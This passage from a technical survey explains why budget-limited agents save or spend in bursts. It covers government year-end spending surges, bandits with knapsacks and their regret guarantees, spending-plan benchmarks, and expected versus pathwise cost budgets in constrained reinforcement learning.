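An agent that saves for rare opportunities will sometimes reach the last period with money left. In the ten-period example, this happens in 39% of runs. The agent is nine times as likely to spend its unit in the last period as in the ninth. Its spending before the last period always returns 10, while its last-period spending returns only 1.9 on average. No other plan does better on average, even though this one might look wasteful to someone who saw only the accounts.

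However, spending surges at the deadline only if good opportunities are rare. When all returns between 0 and 10 are equally likely, an agent with one unit of budget still has it when the last period begins in only 6% of runs, and its spending does not surge.

Government departments often work under this kind of deadline. Most US federal agencies lose any money they have not committed by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, studied federal contracts from 2004 to 2009. Spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year, and made up almost 9% of the year's contract spending.

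To find out whether the late purchases were worse, Liebman and Mahoney used official quality ratings for 686 large information technology projects, worth about $130 billion. Projects that began in the last week of the year had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating, depending on which other characteristics the analysis controlled for. The comparison is not an experiment, and agencies may leave difficult projects until late in the year for other reasons. But the model predicts both the surge and the drop in quality.

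According to Baumann's summary in *Putting it off for later*, they argue that departments hold money back in case of sudden expenses, then spend it because it is about to expire. They propose letting departments carry money over, so that each would build up a reserve once and keep it, and the surge would disappear. The ten-period example supports this reasoning. If the agent could carry its unit into another ten periods that had their own unit to spend, the extra unit would be worth 3.38 there, so the agent would no longer spend it on a return of 1. The US Department of Justice may carry over unspent funds for information technology, and Liebman and Mahoney found a much smaller year-end surge in its technology spending and no similar drop in quality. But this is only one department, and it may differ from the rest in other ways.

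In Liebman and Mahoney's model, spending has diminishing returns, and an agency still holds a reserve and spends what is left at the end. Their findings are therefore evidence about saving and deadlines, but they don't show whether spending within a period is all or nothing.

Baumann instead attributes the year-end rise in spending to procrastination. Departments answer for their performance once a year, so they have a reason to put off the effort of spending well. In a working paper, Baumann reports that capital spending in the last month of the fiscal year is 1.91 times the monthly average for the UK government and 3.06 times the average for Northern Ireland's. In the journal version (Baumann, 2019), Baumann uses UK data to argue against the idea of a reserve for emergencies and proposes a charge on departments' budgets that varies over the year. In Baumann's model, this charge smooths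 spending and makes it more efficient.

Other data confirm that the deadline matters but are weaker evidence of why departments have money left. Eichenauer (2020), in *December Fever in Public Finance*, examined daily records of voluntary contributions by 27 OECD countries to the World Bank from 2002 to 2013 and concluded that the end of the fiscal year causes the surge. Unexpected demands for money reduced year-end spending, which would happen whether countries had been holding a reserve or had merely put off spending. The surge was smaller in countries with better administration, which is easier to explain by incentives or poor management than by uncertainty alone.

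*Year end purchases in Finnish municipalities* (2018) matched budgets with purchases and found that municipalities with more of their budget left at the start of December recorded a larger share of their spending that month, which both explanations predict. Those municipalities then spent less in January and February, which suggests that they had bought some things early that they would have needed anyway, and such purchases waste less than the size of the surge implies.

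Officials may also fear that unspent money will shrink next year's budget. In the dynamic programme, V₀(b) would then be negative, and an agent in the last period would spend even on something with a slightly negative return. Sellers may charge more when governments are in a hurry to spend, a possibility that *Paying over the odds at the end of the fiscal year* examines using Ukrainian procurement auctions from 2017 to 2021. If they do, a government can get poor value at the end of the year even when it buys what it usually buys.

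## Bandits with knapsacks and the choice between spending and saving

An agent that doesn't know the odds of good returns has to learn them by trying its options, and every trial uses some of the budget. If the odds never change, the agent can learn them with little enough of the budget to earn almost as much as one that knew them from the start. If returns can change without warning, no method can guarantee this. Several of the guarantees that are still possible compare the agent only with plans that keep their spending close to a schedule.

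### Arms, costs and time

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, or "arms", and sees only the reward of the arm it picked. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) adds limited resources to this problem. In each round, the chosen arm gives a random reward and uses a random amount of each resource, all between 0 and 1. The distributions of these amounts are fixed but unknown to the agent. The agent has to stop when any resource runs out, so the budgets are pathwise.

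Time is one of the resources, with a budget of T. Pulling any arm uses one unit of time. The agent may also do nothing for a round, which uses time but no other resource.

A shop with a fixed stock and a known number of customers has this problem. Each possible price is an arm. If a customer accepts a price of p, the shop earns p and loses one item. If the customer refuses, the shop keeps the item but has one fewer customer to sell to. When the shop tests a low price, it may sell an item that a later customer would have paid more for.

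In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent that knew all the distributions would always play the arm with the highest average reward. With several budgets, playing a single arm can be a poor plan. Badanidiyuru and colleagues give an example with d resources and d arms, in which each arm gives a reward of 1 and uses one unit of its own resource. With B units of each resource and enough time, playing one arm throughout yields a total reward of B, while alternating among all the arms yields dB.

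### The best mixture of arms

The best policy for an agent that knows the distributions can depend on how much of every resource is left, and it may be very hard to compute. Badanidiyuru and colleagues therefore use a linear program as the standard of comparison. It treats every arm as if it always had its average reward r(x) and average costs cᵢ(x), and it allows the number of plays of each arm, ξ(x), to be a fraction:

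maximise Σ ξ(x)r(x), subject to Σ ξ(x)cᵢ(x) ≤ Bᵢ for every resource i.

*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) still uses the same model and a relaxation of this kind.

No policy can earn more on average than the maximum of this program. At the resources' shadow prices, no arm's average reward exceeds the value of the resources it uses, so the reward earned so far plus the value of the remaining resources cannot rise on average. This sum starts at the program's maximum, so the final reward cannot exceed that maximum on average.

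The corner argument from linear programming also applies, so some optimal mixture uses no more arms than there are resources, counting time as a resource. If money and time are the only resources, two arms are enough, even if the agent has hundreds to choose from.

Suppose the money budget is half a unit per round, so B/T = 0.5. Arm A gives a reward of 1 and costs 1. Arm B gives a reward of 0.4 and costs 0.2.

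- The agent can afford arm A in only half of the rounds, which earns 0.5 a round.
- It can afford arm B in every round, which earns 0.4 a round and leaves more than half of the money unspent.
- If it plays arm A in 37.5% of rounds and arm B in the other 62.5%, it uses all the money and earns 0.625 a round.

Arm B earns 2 per unit of money and arm A earns 1, but the agent can pull only one arm per round. Once it pulls arm B in every round, it can spend more only by switching some rounds to arm A. Each switch costs an extra 0.8 and earns an extra 0.6, so the return on the extra money is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which is the shadow price of money. The shadow price of a round is 0.25.

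| Money per round | Best mixture | Reward per round | Shadow price of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Arm B in 50% of rounds, otherwise nothing | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | Arm A in 37.5%, arm B in 62.5% | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | Arm A in 75%, arm B in 25% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | Arm A in every round | 1 | 0 |

The mixture determines how often the agent plays each arm but not when. Over 1,000 rounds with 500 units of money, the agent could play arm A 375 times and then arm B 625 times, or play all the B rounds first. It could also draw an arm at random in each round, in the same proportions. All of these plans earn about 625, because every round offers the same arms with the same odds.

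However, their spending looks very different over time. The agent that starts with arm A has spent three quarters of its money after 375 rounds. The agent that draws at random has spent about 250 units after 500 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 9. Someone who saw only its running total would think it was pacing itself, although it never spends the scheduled 0.5 in any round. An optimal policy that uses only extreme arms therefore need not spend in bursts.

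### Contexts and the threshold rule

Timing matters again if the agent learns some information about each round, called the context, before it chooses. *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting* (Lin, Yang and Mo, 2026) studies a web platform that decides which users should get a promotion, such as a credit for advertising a job. The context x describes the user. The platform knows the cost c(x, a) of each promotion a but has to learn the promotion's effect τ(x, a), the gain compared with offering nothing.

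For a given price of money λ, the best choice is the promotion with the largest value of

τ(x, a) − λc(x, a).

Offering nothing scores zero, so if there is only one promotion, the platform should offer it when its effect per unit of cost exceeds λ. This is the threshold rule. The all-or-nothing choice now depends on the user, so spending may come in bursts if good prospects arrive together.

The return here is the change that the promotion causes. In an example by Lin and colleagues, a $100 credit raises the chance of a response by 3 percentage points among heavy users and by 15 points among occasional ones. Heavy users respond more often with or without the credit, so a platform that ranked users by their likelihood of responding would spend the money on the group that the credit affects less.

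After each user, their algorithm takes the cost just incurred, subtracts the scheduled amount, B/T, and adds the difference, multiplied by a small step size, to the price. The price never falls below zero. If a credit costs $100 and the budget is $20 per user, each credit raises the price by 80 times the step size, and each user without one lowers it by 20 times the step size. The price therefore stays steady when one user in five gets a credit. The platform also excludes any promotion that costs more than the remaining budget, so no run can overspend.

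Lin and colleagues prove that, if users arrive independently from an unchanging population and effects are linear in the context, their method's total shortfall from the best possible policy grows roughly as √T. In a test with real user features and simulated responses, the shortfall was 498, compared with 620 for the strongest competing method, and the method stayed within budget. The version that did best in this test may not meet the theorem's conditions, so the √T result may not apply to it.

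In *Reoptimization Algorithms for Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (Xu, 2026), the agent solves a new linear program in every period. It knows how often each type of customer arrives and how much capacity each product uses, but not what each match earns. Each period's allowance is the remaining capacity divided by the number of periods left. With 100 units and 50 periods, the first allowance is 2. If the agent uses 4 units in the first period, the next allowance is 96/49, or about 1.96. The program allocates each allowance to the matches with the best estimated rewards, so spending is even only on average, as under Arlotto and Xie's policy.

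Xu's total shortfall grows as (ln T)³, much more slowly than √T for long horizons. This is possible because the costs are known, so the agent has to learn only the rewards.

Both methods assume that contexts arrive at random. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) lets an adversary choose them and allows a budget of any size. The shortfall still grows roughly as √T, but the agent may overspend by an amount that the analysis bounds separately.

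### How PrimalDualBwK learns

Without contexts, the agent has to learn both the arms' averages and the prices of the resources. Badanidiyuru and colleagues do this with an algorithm called PrimalDualBwK. They first change the units so that every budget equals B, the smallest one. A round then uses B/T units of time. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Play every arm once, and set the price of every resource to 1.
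2. For each arm, take the highest average reward and the lowest average costs that are plausible given its results so far.
3. Value those costs at the current prices, and play the arm with the most reward per unit of priced cost.
4. Multiply the price of each resource by (1 + ε)ᶜ, where c is the low estimate of how much of it the arm uses and ε = √(ln d/B).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a resource runs out.

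The optimistic estimates in step 2 make the agent explore. An arm with few trials has a wide range of plausible values, so its optimistic estimate is high and the agent tries it again. If the arm is bad, the range narrows around a poor value and the agent moves on. Step 4 raises the penalty for using heavily used resources, which moves the agent towards arms that use the others.

The two-arm example shows how the prices lead the agent to the right mixture. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and 5,000 units of money, and that rewards and costs never vary, so one trial of each arm reveals them. Each round uses 0.5 of the new time units. With both prices at 1, arm A earns 1 for a priced cost of 1.5, and arm B earns 0.4 for a priced cost of 0.7. Arm A has the better ratio of reward to priced cost, so the agent starts with it.

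Arm A uses more money than time, so the price of money rises relative to the price of time. After about 70 rounds, the ratio of the two prices reaches 1.5, where the arms are equally good value. From then on, each play of arm A multiplies the ratio by (1 + ε)^0.5, and each play of arm B divides it by (1 + ε)^0.3. The ratio stays near 1.5 only if the agent plays arm A three times for every five plays of arm B, which is the optimal mixture of 37.5% arm A and 62.5% arm B.

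The opening run of arm A puts the agent 35 units ahead of its spending schedule, so the money runs out about 70 rounds early and the agent earns about 6,232 instead of 6,250. After that run, the agent spreads its pulls of the expensive arm almost evenly over time, although the linear program would allow any order.

### How much learning costs

Researchers measure the cost of learning by regret, which is the benchmark's expected reward minus the agent's. Here the benchmark is the best policy for an agent that knows all the distributions, and OPT is its expected reward. With m arms and leaving out logarithmic factors, the regret of PrimalDualBwK is at most of order

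√(m·OPT) + OPT·√(m/B).

In the example, if rewards and costs were random, the two terms would be about 112 and 125, together 4% of OPT. With 100 times as many rounds and 100 times the money, the terms would be ten times as large but only 0.4% of OPT. An agent with a long horizon and a large budget therefore loses very little by starting with no knowledge of the arms. When the budget is small, the bound does not usefully limit the loss. For example, an agent with 10 units of money and 40 arms may run out of money before it has tried them all.

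Badanidiyuru and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this worst-case regret by more than logarithmic factors. In their hardest cases, every arm gives a reward of 1 and each trial uses either one unit of a resource or none, but one arm uses slightly less on average than the others. The agent can find that arm only by trying every arm many times, which uses up some of the resource.

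These bounds also limit how much the agent loses because its budget must hold on every path, while the linear program's budget must hold only in expectation. That loss was large in the earlier example with one unit and ten periods, but with thousands of units and unchanging odds, random variations in spending largely cancel out.

*Bandits with Knapsacks beyond the Worst-Case Analysis* (Sankararaman and Slivkins, 2020) studies an algorithm by Agrawal and Devanur that solves the linear program in every round with optimistic estimates and a slightly reduced budget. The paper proves that regret can grow as slowly as log T if time and one other resource are the only limits and the best mixture uses only one arm besides doing nothing. It also shows that if either condition fails, regret grows at least as fast as √T in a wide range of cases. The example above fails the second condition because its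 best mixture needs both arms.

### The spend-or-save dilemma

All of these results assume that the odds stay the same. *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2018) studies the case where an adversary can choose any sequence of rewards and resource use in advance, so the agent can no longer use early rounds to predict later ones.

"Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks" gives an example with T rounds and a budget of T/2. One arm does nothing. The other uses 1 unit of the budget per round and gives a reward of 1/2 in each round of the first half. In the second half, its reward is either 1 in every round or 0 in every round. The first half is the same in both cases, so the agent has to decide how much of the budget to save before it knows whether saving is worthwhile.

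The benchmark is the best fixed mixture of the two arms, chosen with knowledge of the whole sequence. If the second half is good, this mixture spends in half of the rounds throughout and earns 3T/8. If the second half is bad, it spends in every round until the money runs out and earns T/4. For 1,600 rounds and a budget of 800, these benchmarks are 600 and 400. Here is how the agent compares with them:

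| Share of budget spent in first half | Reward if second half is good | Reward if second half is bad | Regret if good | Regret if bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 0 | −200 | 400 |
| 50% | 600 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 75% | 500 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| 100% | 400 | 400 | 200 | 0 |

If the agent spends a share x of its budget in the first half, its regret is xT/4 − T/8 in the good case and T/4 − xT/4 in the bad case. Raising x increases the first and decreases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at x = 3/4, where both are T/16. Randomising doesn't help, because expected reward depends only on average spending in each half.

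A regret of T/16 grows in proportion to T, so an agent with a million rounds loses the same share of the benchmark as one with 1,600. If regret were of order √T, its ratio to the number of rounds would fall from about 2.5% to 0.1%.

The agent splits its budget here only because it is guarding against the worst case. If it knew the probability of a good second half, it would save everything when that probability was above one half, and otherwise spend everything in the first half. Minimising the larger of two regrets calls for intermediate amounts, as lowering the clinic's busiest day did.

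### Settling for a share of the benchmark

Immorlica and colleagues instead measure success by the competitive ratio, the benchmark's reward divided by the agent's. In the example, spending 80% of the budget in the first half earns 480 or 320, compared with benchmarks of 600 and 400. The ratio is 5/4 in both cases, and no other split of the budget gives a lower worst-case ratio.

Longer sequences of surprises make the ratio much worse. With only two arms and one resource, Immorlica and colleagues construct cases in which every algorithm's ratio grows at least as fast as log T, because the agent must commit much of its budget before it knows what will follow. They also give an algorithm whose ratio grows no faster than log T. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so ignoring constants, the algorithm would be guaranteed about a fourteenth of the benchmark over a million rounds.

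The ratio also depends on the benchmark. It can be as bad as T/B² against the best policy that may change arms in every round. If the benchmark is the best single arm, picking an arm at random and playing it forever can do about as well as any method. Immorlica and colleagues therefore use a benchmark between these two, the best fixed mixture of arms.

Their algorithm, LagrangeBwK, is a game between two learners. One picks an arm. The other picks a resource and tries to make the first learner's payoff small. If the arm pays r and uses c units of the chosen resource, the payoff is

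r + 1 − (T/B)c.

The second learner does best by picking a resource that the arm uses faster than its schedule of B/T allows. For time, which every arm uses exactly on schedule, the payoff is simply r. In the earlier two-arm example, the payoffs are:

| | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 0 | 1 |
| Arm B | 1 | 0.4 |

If the first learner plays arm A 37.5% of the time, its average payoff is 0.625 whichever resource the second learner picks. Solving the game therefore gives the best mixture of arms and its reward. When the odds stay the same from round to round and the budget is proportional to the number of rounds T, LagrangeBwK has nearly the best possible regret. When returns change over time, Immorlica and colleagues run it with a different weight on resource use.

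Castiglioni and co-workers later improved the ratio to a constant for budgets proportional to T, according to *A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The agent then earns at least a fixed share of the benchmark, but it may still fall short of it by an amount proportional to T.

### Following a spending plan

Advertisers usually know something about the future. Meta and Google predict how internet traffic will vary over the day and give each advertiser a spending plan that divides the budget unevenly over time. A control program tries to keep spending close to the plan. In *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) study what a learning algorithm can achieve with such a plan when rewards and costs can change arbitrarily.

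The plan sets an amount Bₜ for each round t, and the amounts add up to B. The agent may spend more than Bₜ in a round as long as its total spending stays within B, but the benchmark's expected spending must stay within Bₜ in every round. If the agent sees the current rewards and costs before choosing, the benchmark can use a different mixture in each round. If the agent sees them only afterwards, the benchmark must use the same mixture throughout.

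In both settings, Stradi and colleagues prove that regret grows roughly as √T/ρ, where ρ is the smallest amount in the plan. Their agent applies a penalty for using each resource, which tends to rise when spending exceeds the plan and fall when spending is below it.

An even plan, which allows spending 0.5 in each of the 1,600 rounds, removes the regret from the spend-or-save example. An agent that follows the plan earns 600 or, in the bad case, 200, and so does the best fixed mixture that obeys it. But in the bad case the old benchmark was 400, the reward from spending early. The agent still earns half of that, and its regret is zero only because the benchmark is now lower. How useful the guarantee is therefore depends on how good the forecast behind the plan is.

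Because of the factor of 1/ρ, the bound is tightest for balanced plans. A bang-bang plan spends nothing in some rounds, which makes the bound infinite. Stradi and colleagues handle plans with very small amounts by scaling the whole plan down slightly and capping the price. Regret then grows roughly as T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, this is 1,000 for 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 for growth as √T.

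They also let the benchmark exceed the plan in some rounds, which adds the total of these excesses, divided by ρ, to the bound. This total can be large even when cumulative spending stays close to the plan. For example, a benchmark that spends 1 in every second round and nothing in the others spends the same total as an even plan of 0.5 per round, and its cumulative spending is never more than half a unit from the plan's. But it exceeds the plan by 0.5 in half of the rounds, so the addition to the bound is proportional to T.

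### Measuring distance from the schedule

Braverman and colleagues had a more tolerant measure. In their 2025 paper, they compare cumulative spending with a schedule that never exceeds B/T per round, and add up the gaps over all rounds:

D = Σₜ |(amount spent by round t) − (amount scheduled by round t)|.

This is a form of the earth mover's distance, which measures how much material moves and how far, so moving one unit of spending by ten rounds adds 10 to D. The benchmark is the best plan, from a chosen set, whose distance is at most D. The agent's regret is at most of order √T + √D, ignoring factors that depend on the number of arms and plans.

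This distance matters because the algorithm lets the agent's price of money change by at most a small amount η in each round. If a plan moves a unit of spending by k rounds, its cost at the agent's prices changes by at most ηk. The agent can therefore compete with a plan that departs from the schedule briefly, but not with one that moves much of the budget by many rounds. The proof also requires that no arm's reward exceeds a fixed multiple of its cost, so that running out of money slightly early cannot lose a large reward.

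The bound is useful only if D grows more slowly than T². In the spend-or-save example, the plan that spends everything in the first half has a distance of about T²/8, so the benchmark excludes it.

An intermediate benchmark divides the rounds into windows of length w. It may use a different mixture in each window but must keep to the scheduled total for that window. Regret is then of order T/√w + √(wT), and Braverman and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The first term is large when windows are short, because the benchmark can change to the best arm too often for the agent to keep up. The second is large when windows are long, because the agent faces a new choice between spending and saving in every window. The two terms are equal when w = √T, which gives regret of order T^(3/4).

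For long windows, the proof uses returns that follow a random walk, so the expected future return always equals the current one. An agent that cannot see future returns then has no reason to prefer spending or saving. The benchmark is computed with those returns known, and it spends its budget in the better half of each window.

### A tighter measure

A year later, the same researchers improved the result in *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026), replacing the sum of the gaps with the largest single gap, G. The benchmark is now the best of F given plans, known as experts, whose cumulative spending never differs from a common schedule by more than G. If the agent can split its choice between options and sees the current rewards and costs before choosing, its regret is of order G√(log F). If it sees them only after choosing, its regret is of order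 (G + √T)√(log F). Both bounds are the best possible up to constant factors. The proof still needs the limit on reward per unit of cost.

In the simplest example, a stream of balls alternates between red and blue. The agent sees the value of each ball, decides what fraction of it to take, and can take up to half of the balls in total. It aims to do nearly as well as the better of two plans, taking all the red balls or taking all the blue ones. The cumulative spending of the two plans never differs by more than one ball. The 2025 bound for this problem grows as √T, where T is the number of balls, but the new algorithm's regret stays below a constant for any T.

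The table compares the two measures for 10,000 rounds, a budget of 5,000 and an even schedule of 0.5 per round. The last two columns give the amounts that enter the 2025 and 2026 bounds, omitting the bounds' constants and other terms.

| Spending pattern | Sum of gaps, D | √D | Largest gap, G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in every odd round | 2,500 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1 for 100 rounds, 0 for 100 rounds, repeated | 250,000 | 500 | 50 |
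| 1 throughout the first half, then 0 | 12,500,000 | 3,536 | 2,500 |

All three patterns are bang-bang, but their bursts differ in length, which determines whether an agent can learn to match them when returns are unpredictable. It can when the bursts are short, but with the last pattern either bound is a large part of the total budget.

Most earlier algorithms use prices to penalize the agent for departing from a fixed schedule. Braverman and colleagues instead compare the agent's reward and its spending with the same changing mixture of experts, and choose the action and the price of money together. The agent can then leave the schedule for a while to follow a good expert without being penalized for the departure itself. However, the 2026 algorithm needs to see the reward and spending that every action would have produced, while the 2025 algorithm needs only the results of the action it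 took.

### Why these guarantees favour pacing

A benchmark that stays near a spending schedule leaves out plans that save most of the budget for a late opportunity. In the spend-or-save example, if the second half is good, the best plan saves everything for it and earns 800, while pacing earns 600. That plan is as far from an even schedule as the plan that spends everything first, so the agent can miss the extra 200 and still incur no regret against the benchmark.

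The price updates have a similar effect. When an agent spends less than scheduled, the price of money falls and the agent starts to accept lower returns. This correction is sensible if every round has the same odds, because low spending then suggests the price was too high. But if the agent spends little because better returns are coming, the correction makes it buy opportunities it should refuse.

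But the schedule can be uneven. Stradi and colleagues accept any plan whose amounts add up to the budget, and the 2026 benchmark of Braverman and colleagues can use any spending pattern as its common schedule. An agent with a reliable forecast could use its own bang-bang plan as the schedule, and would then stay close to it by spending in long bursts.

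## What the theory predicts for constrained reinforcement learning

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), unlike in a bandit problem, the agent's actions affect which state it reaches next, and so which opportunities it will have. If the budget limits expected cost, the problem is still a linear program and the threshold rule still applies. The best policy may then spend very unevenly across episodes. Pathwise budgets and discounted costs lead to different predictions.

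### The linear program

A CMDP has states s, actions a, a reward r(s, a), a cost c(s, a) and a budget B. An episode starts in state s with probability μ(s), and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The standard version multiplies rewards and costs at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

A policy's total reward is not linear in its action probabilities, because a change of action in one state alters how often the agent reaches the others. But it is linear in N(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, counting each time at step t as γᵗ. The problem is therefore to

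maximise Σ N(s, a)r(s, a), subject to Σ N(s, a)c(s, a) ≤ B,

where no N(s, a) is negative and every state s satisfies

Σₐ N(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′)N(s′, a′).

The last equation means that every visit to a state is either the start of an episode or an arrival from the previous step. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) uses this program with every N multiplied by 1 − γ. Under the policy given by the solution, the agent in state s takes action a with probability N(s, a) divided by the sum of N over all actions in s.

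The corner argument limits the number of states in which the agent needs to randomise. If a policy visits 50 states, there are 50 flow equations and one budget, so a corner has at most 51 positive values of N. Each visited state needs at least one of these values, which leaves at most one state with two actions. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a general version, in which an agent with M budgets needs at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises.

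Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, had reached a similar result for long-run averages by replacing the limit with a penalty λ per unit of cost. As λ rises, the best policy's average cost and average reward either fall or stay the same. If the average cost jumps from above the limit to below it at some λ, an optimal policy tosses a biased coin at each step to choose between two deterministic policies. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that, with a single limit, an agent with memory can rotate between the two policies in a fixed pattern instead of tossing a coin.

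In a CMDP, the agent should take a costly action when ΔR/ΔC exceeds the price λ, where ΔR and ΔC are the expected total reward and expected total cost that the action adds compared with the alternative. Both quantities include everything that follows from the action. For example, if a robot gains 10 by crossing a hazard at a cost of 5, the ratio is 2. If the crossing also leads to a place that costs another 15 to leave, the ratio is only 0.5.

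The rule determines how often the agent takes each action, but the action itself may be moderate. Suppose that a robot can move at three speeds:

| Speed | Reward | Cost | Net value at λ = 0.5 | Net value at λ = 1 | Net value at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 | −2 |
| Fast | 8 | 5 | 5.5 | 3 | −12 |

With a Lagrange multiplier of 1 on cost, the robot should always move at medium speed. If reward and cost were both proportional to speed, it would choose only the lowest or highest speed. A trained policy that steadily takes a moderate action is therefore consistent with the theory, but one that often randomises in many states is harder to explain.

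### Concentration across episodes

An expected budget allows costs to be pooled across episodes, which can concentrate most of the cost in a few of them. Suppose one episode in 100 contains a state where each unit of cost earns a reward of 3, up to 100 units. In all other states, each unit earns 1. The expected budget is 1 per episode.

| Plan | Cost in the rare episode | Cost in each other episode | Average cost | Average reward from spending |
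|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend evenly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Spend only in the rare state | 100 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The optimal policy spends 100 in the rare episode, which occurs one time in 100, and nothing in the rest. It earns almost three times as much as even spending and meets the same limit on average spending, although the rare episode uses a hundred times the budget. Under a pathwise budget, which would limit spending in every episode to 1, the agent could not earn more than 1.02.

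This requires a policy that detects the rare state and an environment in which one episode can incur 100 units of cost. If an episode could cost at most 10, the agent would spend 10 in the rare episode and an average of 0.9 in each of the others. The rate cap and episode length therefore limit the cost of the worst episode, even when the expected budget does not.

Several researchers have criticised expected budgets for this reason. *SteinGate* (2026) objects that a policy can offset rare catastrophic failures with many safe runs. The same can happen within an episode. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) warns that policies that satisfy their budget in expectation can still behave unsafely in short bursts.

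Someone who tests the policy can also miss this pattern if they look only at the average cost. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) describe a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well below their limit of 25. They therefore also measure the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes, which is 100 here. In the rare-state example, that measure would be 10, compared with a budget of 1.

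Even the mean is hard to estimate when spending is concentrated in rare episodes. A test of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of including no rare episode, in which case the optimal policy appears to spend nothing. It has a 26% chance of including two or more, in which case the policy appears to spend at least twice its budget.

Pooling also makes the best action in one state depend on how often episodes start in another. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an example with two states, left and right. Moving from left to right uses up one unit of a safety allowance, and each step spent on the right adds one. Episodes that start on the right build up a surplus that can offset moves in episodes that start on the left. The optimal policy therefore depends on the mix of starting states, and it usually randomises. Without a constraint, a single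 policy would be optimal from both starting states.

### Remaining budget as a policy input

Under an expected budget, the agent does not need to track what it has spent, because its later actions cannot change past cost and the penalty per unit of further cost is constant. A policy that depends only on the current state can match the expected reward and cost of any policy that uses the whole history.

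That is no longer true under a pathwise budget. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) proves this with an agent that can go left or right. Going left earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, after which the agent faces the same choice. Going right ends the episode. Suppose the budget is 3 and each move left earns 1.

| Policy | Average reward | Average damage | Episodes with damage above 3 |
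|---|---|---|---|
| Left three times, then right | 3 | 3 | 0% |
| Left with probability 3/4 each time | 3 | 3 | 32% |
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The first two policies are equally good under an expected budget. Under a pathwise budget, a policy that does not count its moves must always go right, because any fixed chance of going left could produce four left moves in a row. Castellano and colleagues prove that adding the remaining budget to the state is enough.

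An action's minimal budget is the least that the agent must have left to take the action and still be certain of staying within the limit. It depends on the worst possible outcome, however unlikely. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a unit of damage and no later consequences, its expected damage is 0.001 but its minimal budget is 1. An agent that obeys a pathwise budget will therefore often finish with some of it unspent, because the accident it had to allow for did not happen.

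*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a training method by giving the policy the remaining budget as an extra input and replacing the normal reward with a large penalty once the budget is negative. The problem then has no separate constraint, so any standard algorithm can train the policy. As the penalty grows, the best achievable value approaches that of a problem with an infinite penalty, in which no run may overspend. With a finite penalty, an agent that overspends late in an episode receives a smaller total penalty, because fewer steps remain.

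The agent needs some way to track its remaining budget. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* notes that a model in which costs reduce the chance of continuing cannot reproduce a pathwise budget exactly unless the state includes the accumulated cost.

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by the same group, argues that this input is often crucial for average limits too. In its example, a robot can take either of two paths through a hazard, and both meet the limit. The paths cross, and a robot that switches paths at the crossing may exceed the limit. But this argument applies only to individual runs. If only the average matters, a policy without memory can choose at random at the crossing so that robots take each exit as often as they would without switching. Some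 robots then spend more and others less, but the average is unchanged. The input may still make learning easier.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) point out in *Beyond Hard Constraints* that using the exact remaining budget can break even an expected limit. Their method permits an action if the lowest achievable expected cost from then on fits within the current budget. Suppose the budget is 1 and an action leads, with equal probability, to a good state where the agent can avoid all further cost or a bad state where it must incur 2. The lowest expected cost is 1, so the method allows the action. If the agent takes a budget of 1 into either state, it may incur 1 in the good state and must incur 2 in the bad one, for an average of 1.5, which exceeds the budget.

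Brahmanage and Kumar instead adjust the budget for good or bad luck. Without discounting, the agent gets a budget of 0 in the good state and 2 in the bad one, which averages 1. This rule guarantees that expected cost stays within the limit, but it can be stricter than necessary. In the rare-state example, where the agent can always avoid cost, it would start every episode with a budget of 1 and exclude the plan that spends 100.

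*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) adds the cumulative violation of a long-run average limit to the state. Its penalty grows with the violation and is zero while the agent is within its allowance. If the allowance is 0.1 per step, then after 1,000 steps without cost the agent has a surplus of 100 and could incur a cost of 1 at each of the next 111 steps without penalty. The agent can therefore save allowance for a long burst of costs while keeping its average within the limit.

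### Policies that cannot observe budget or time

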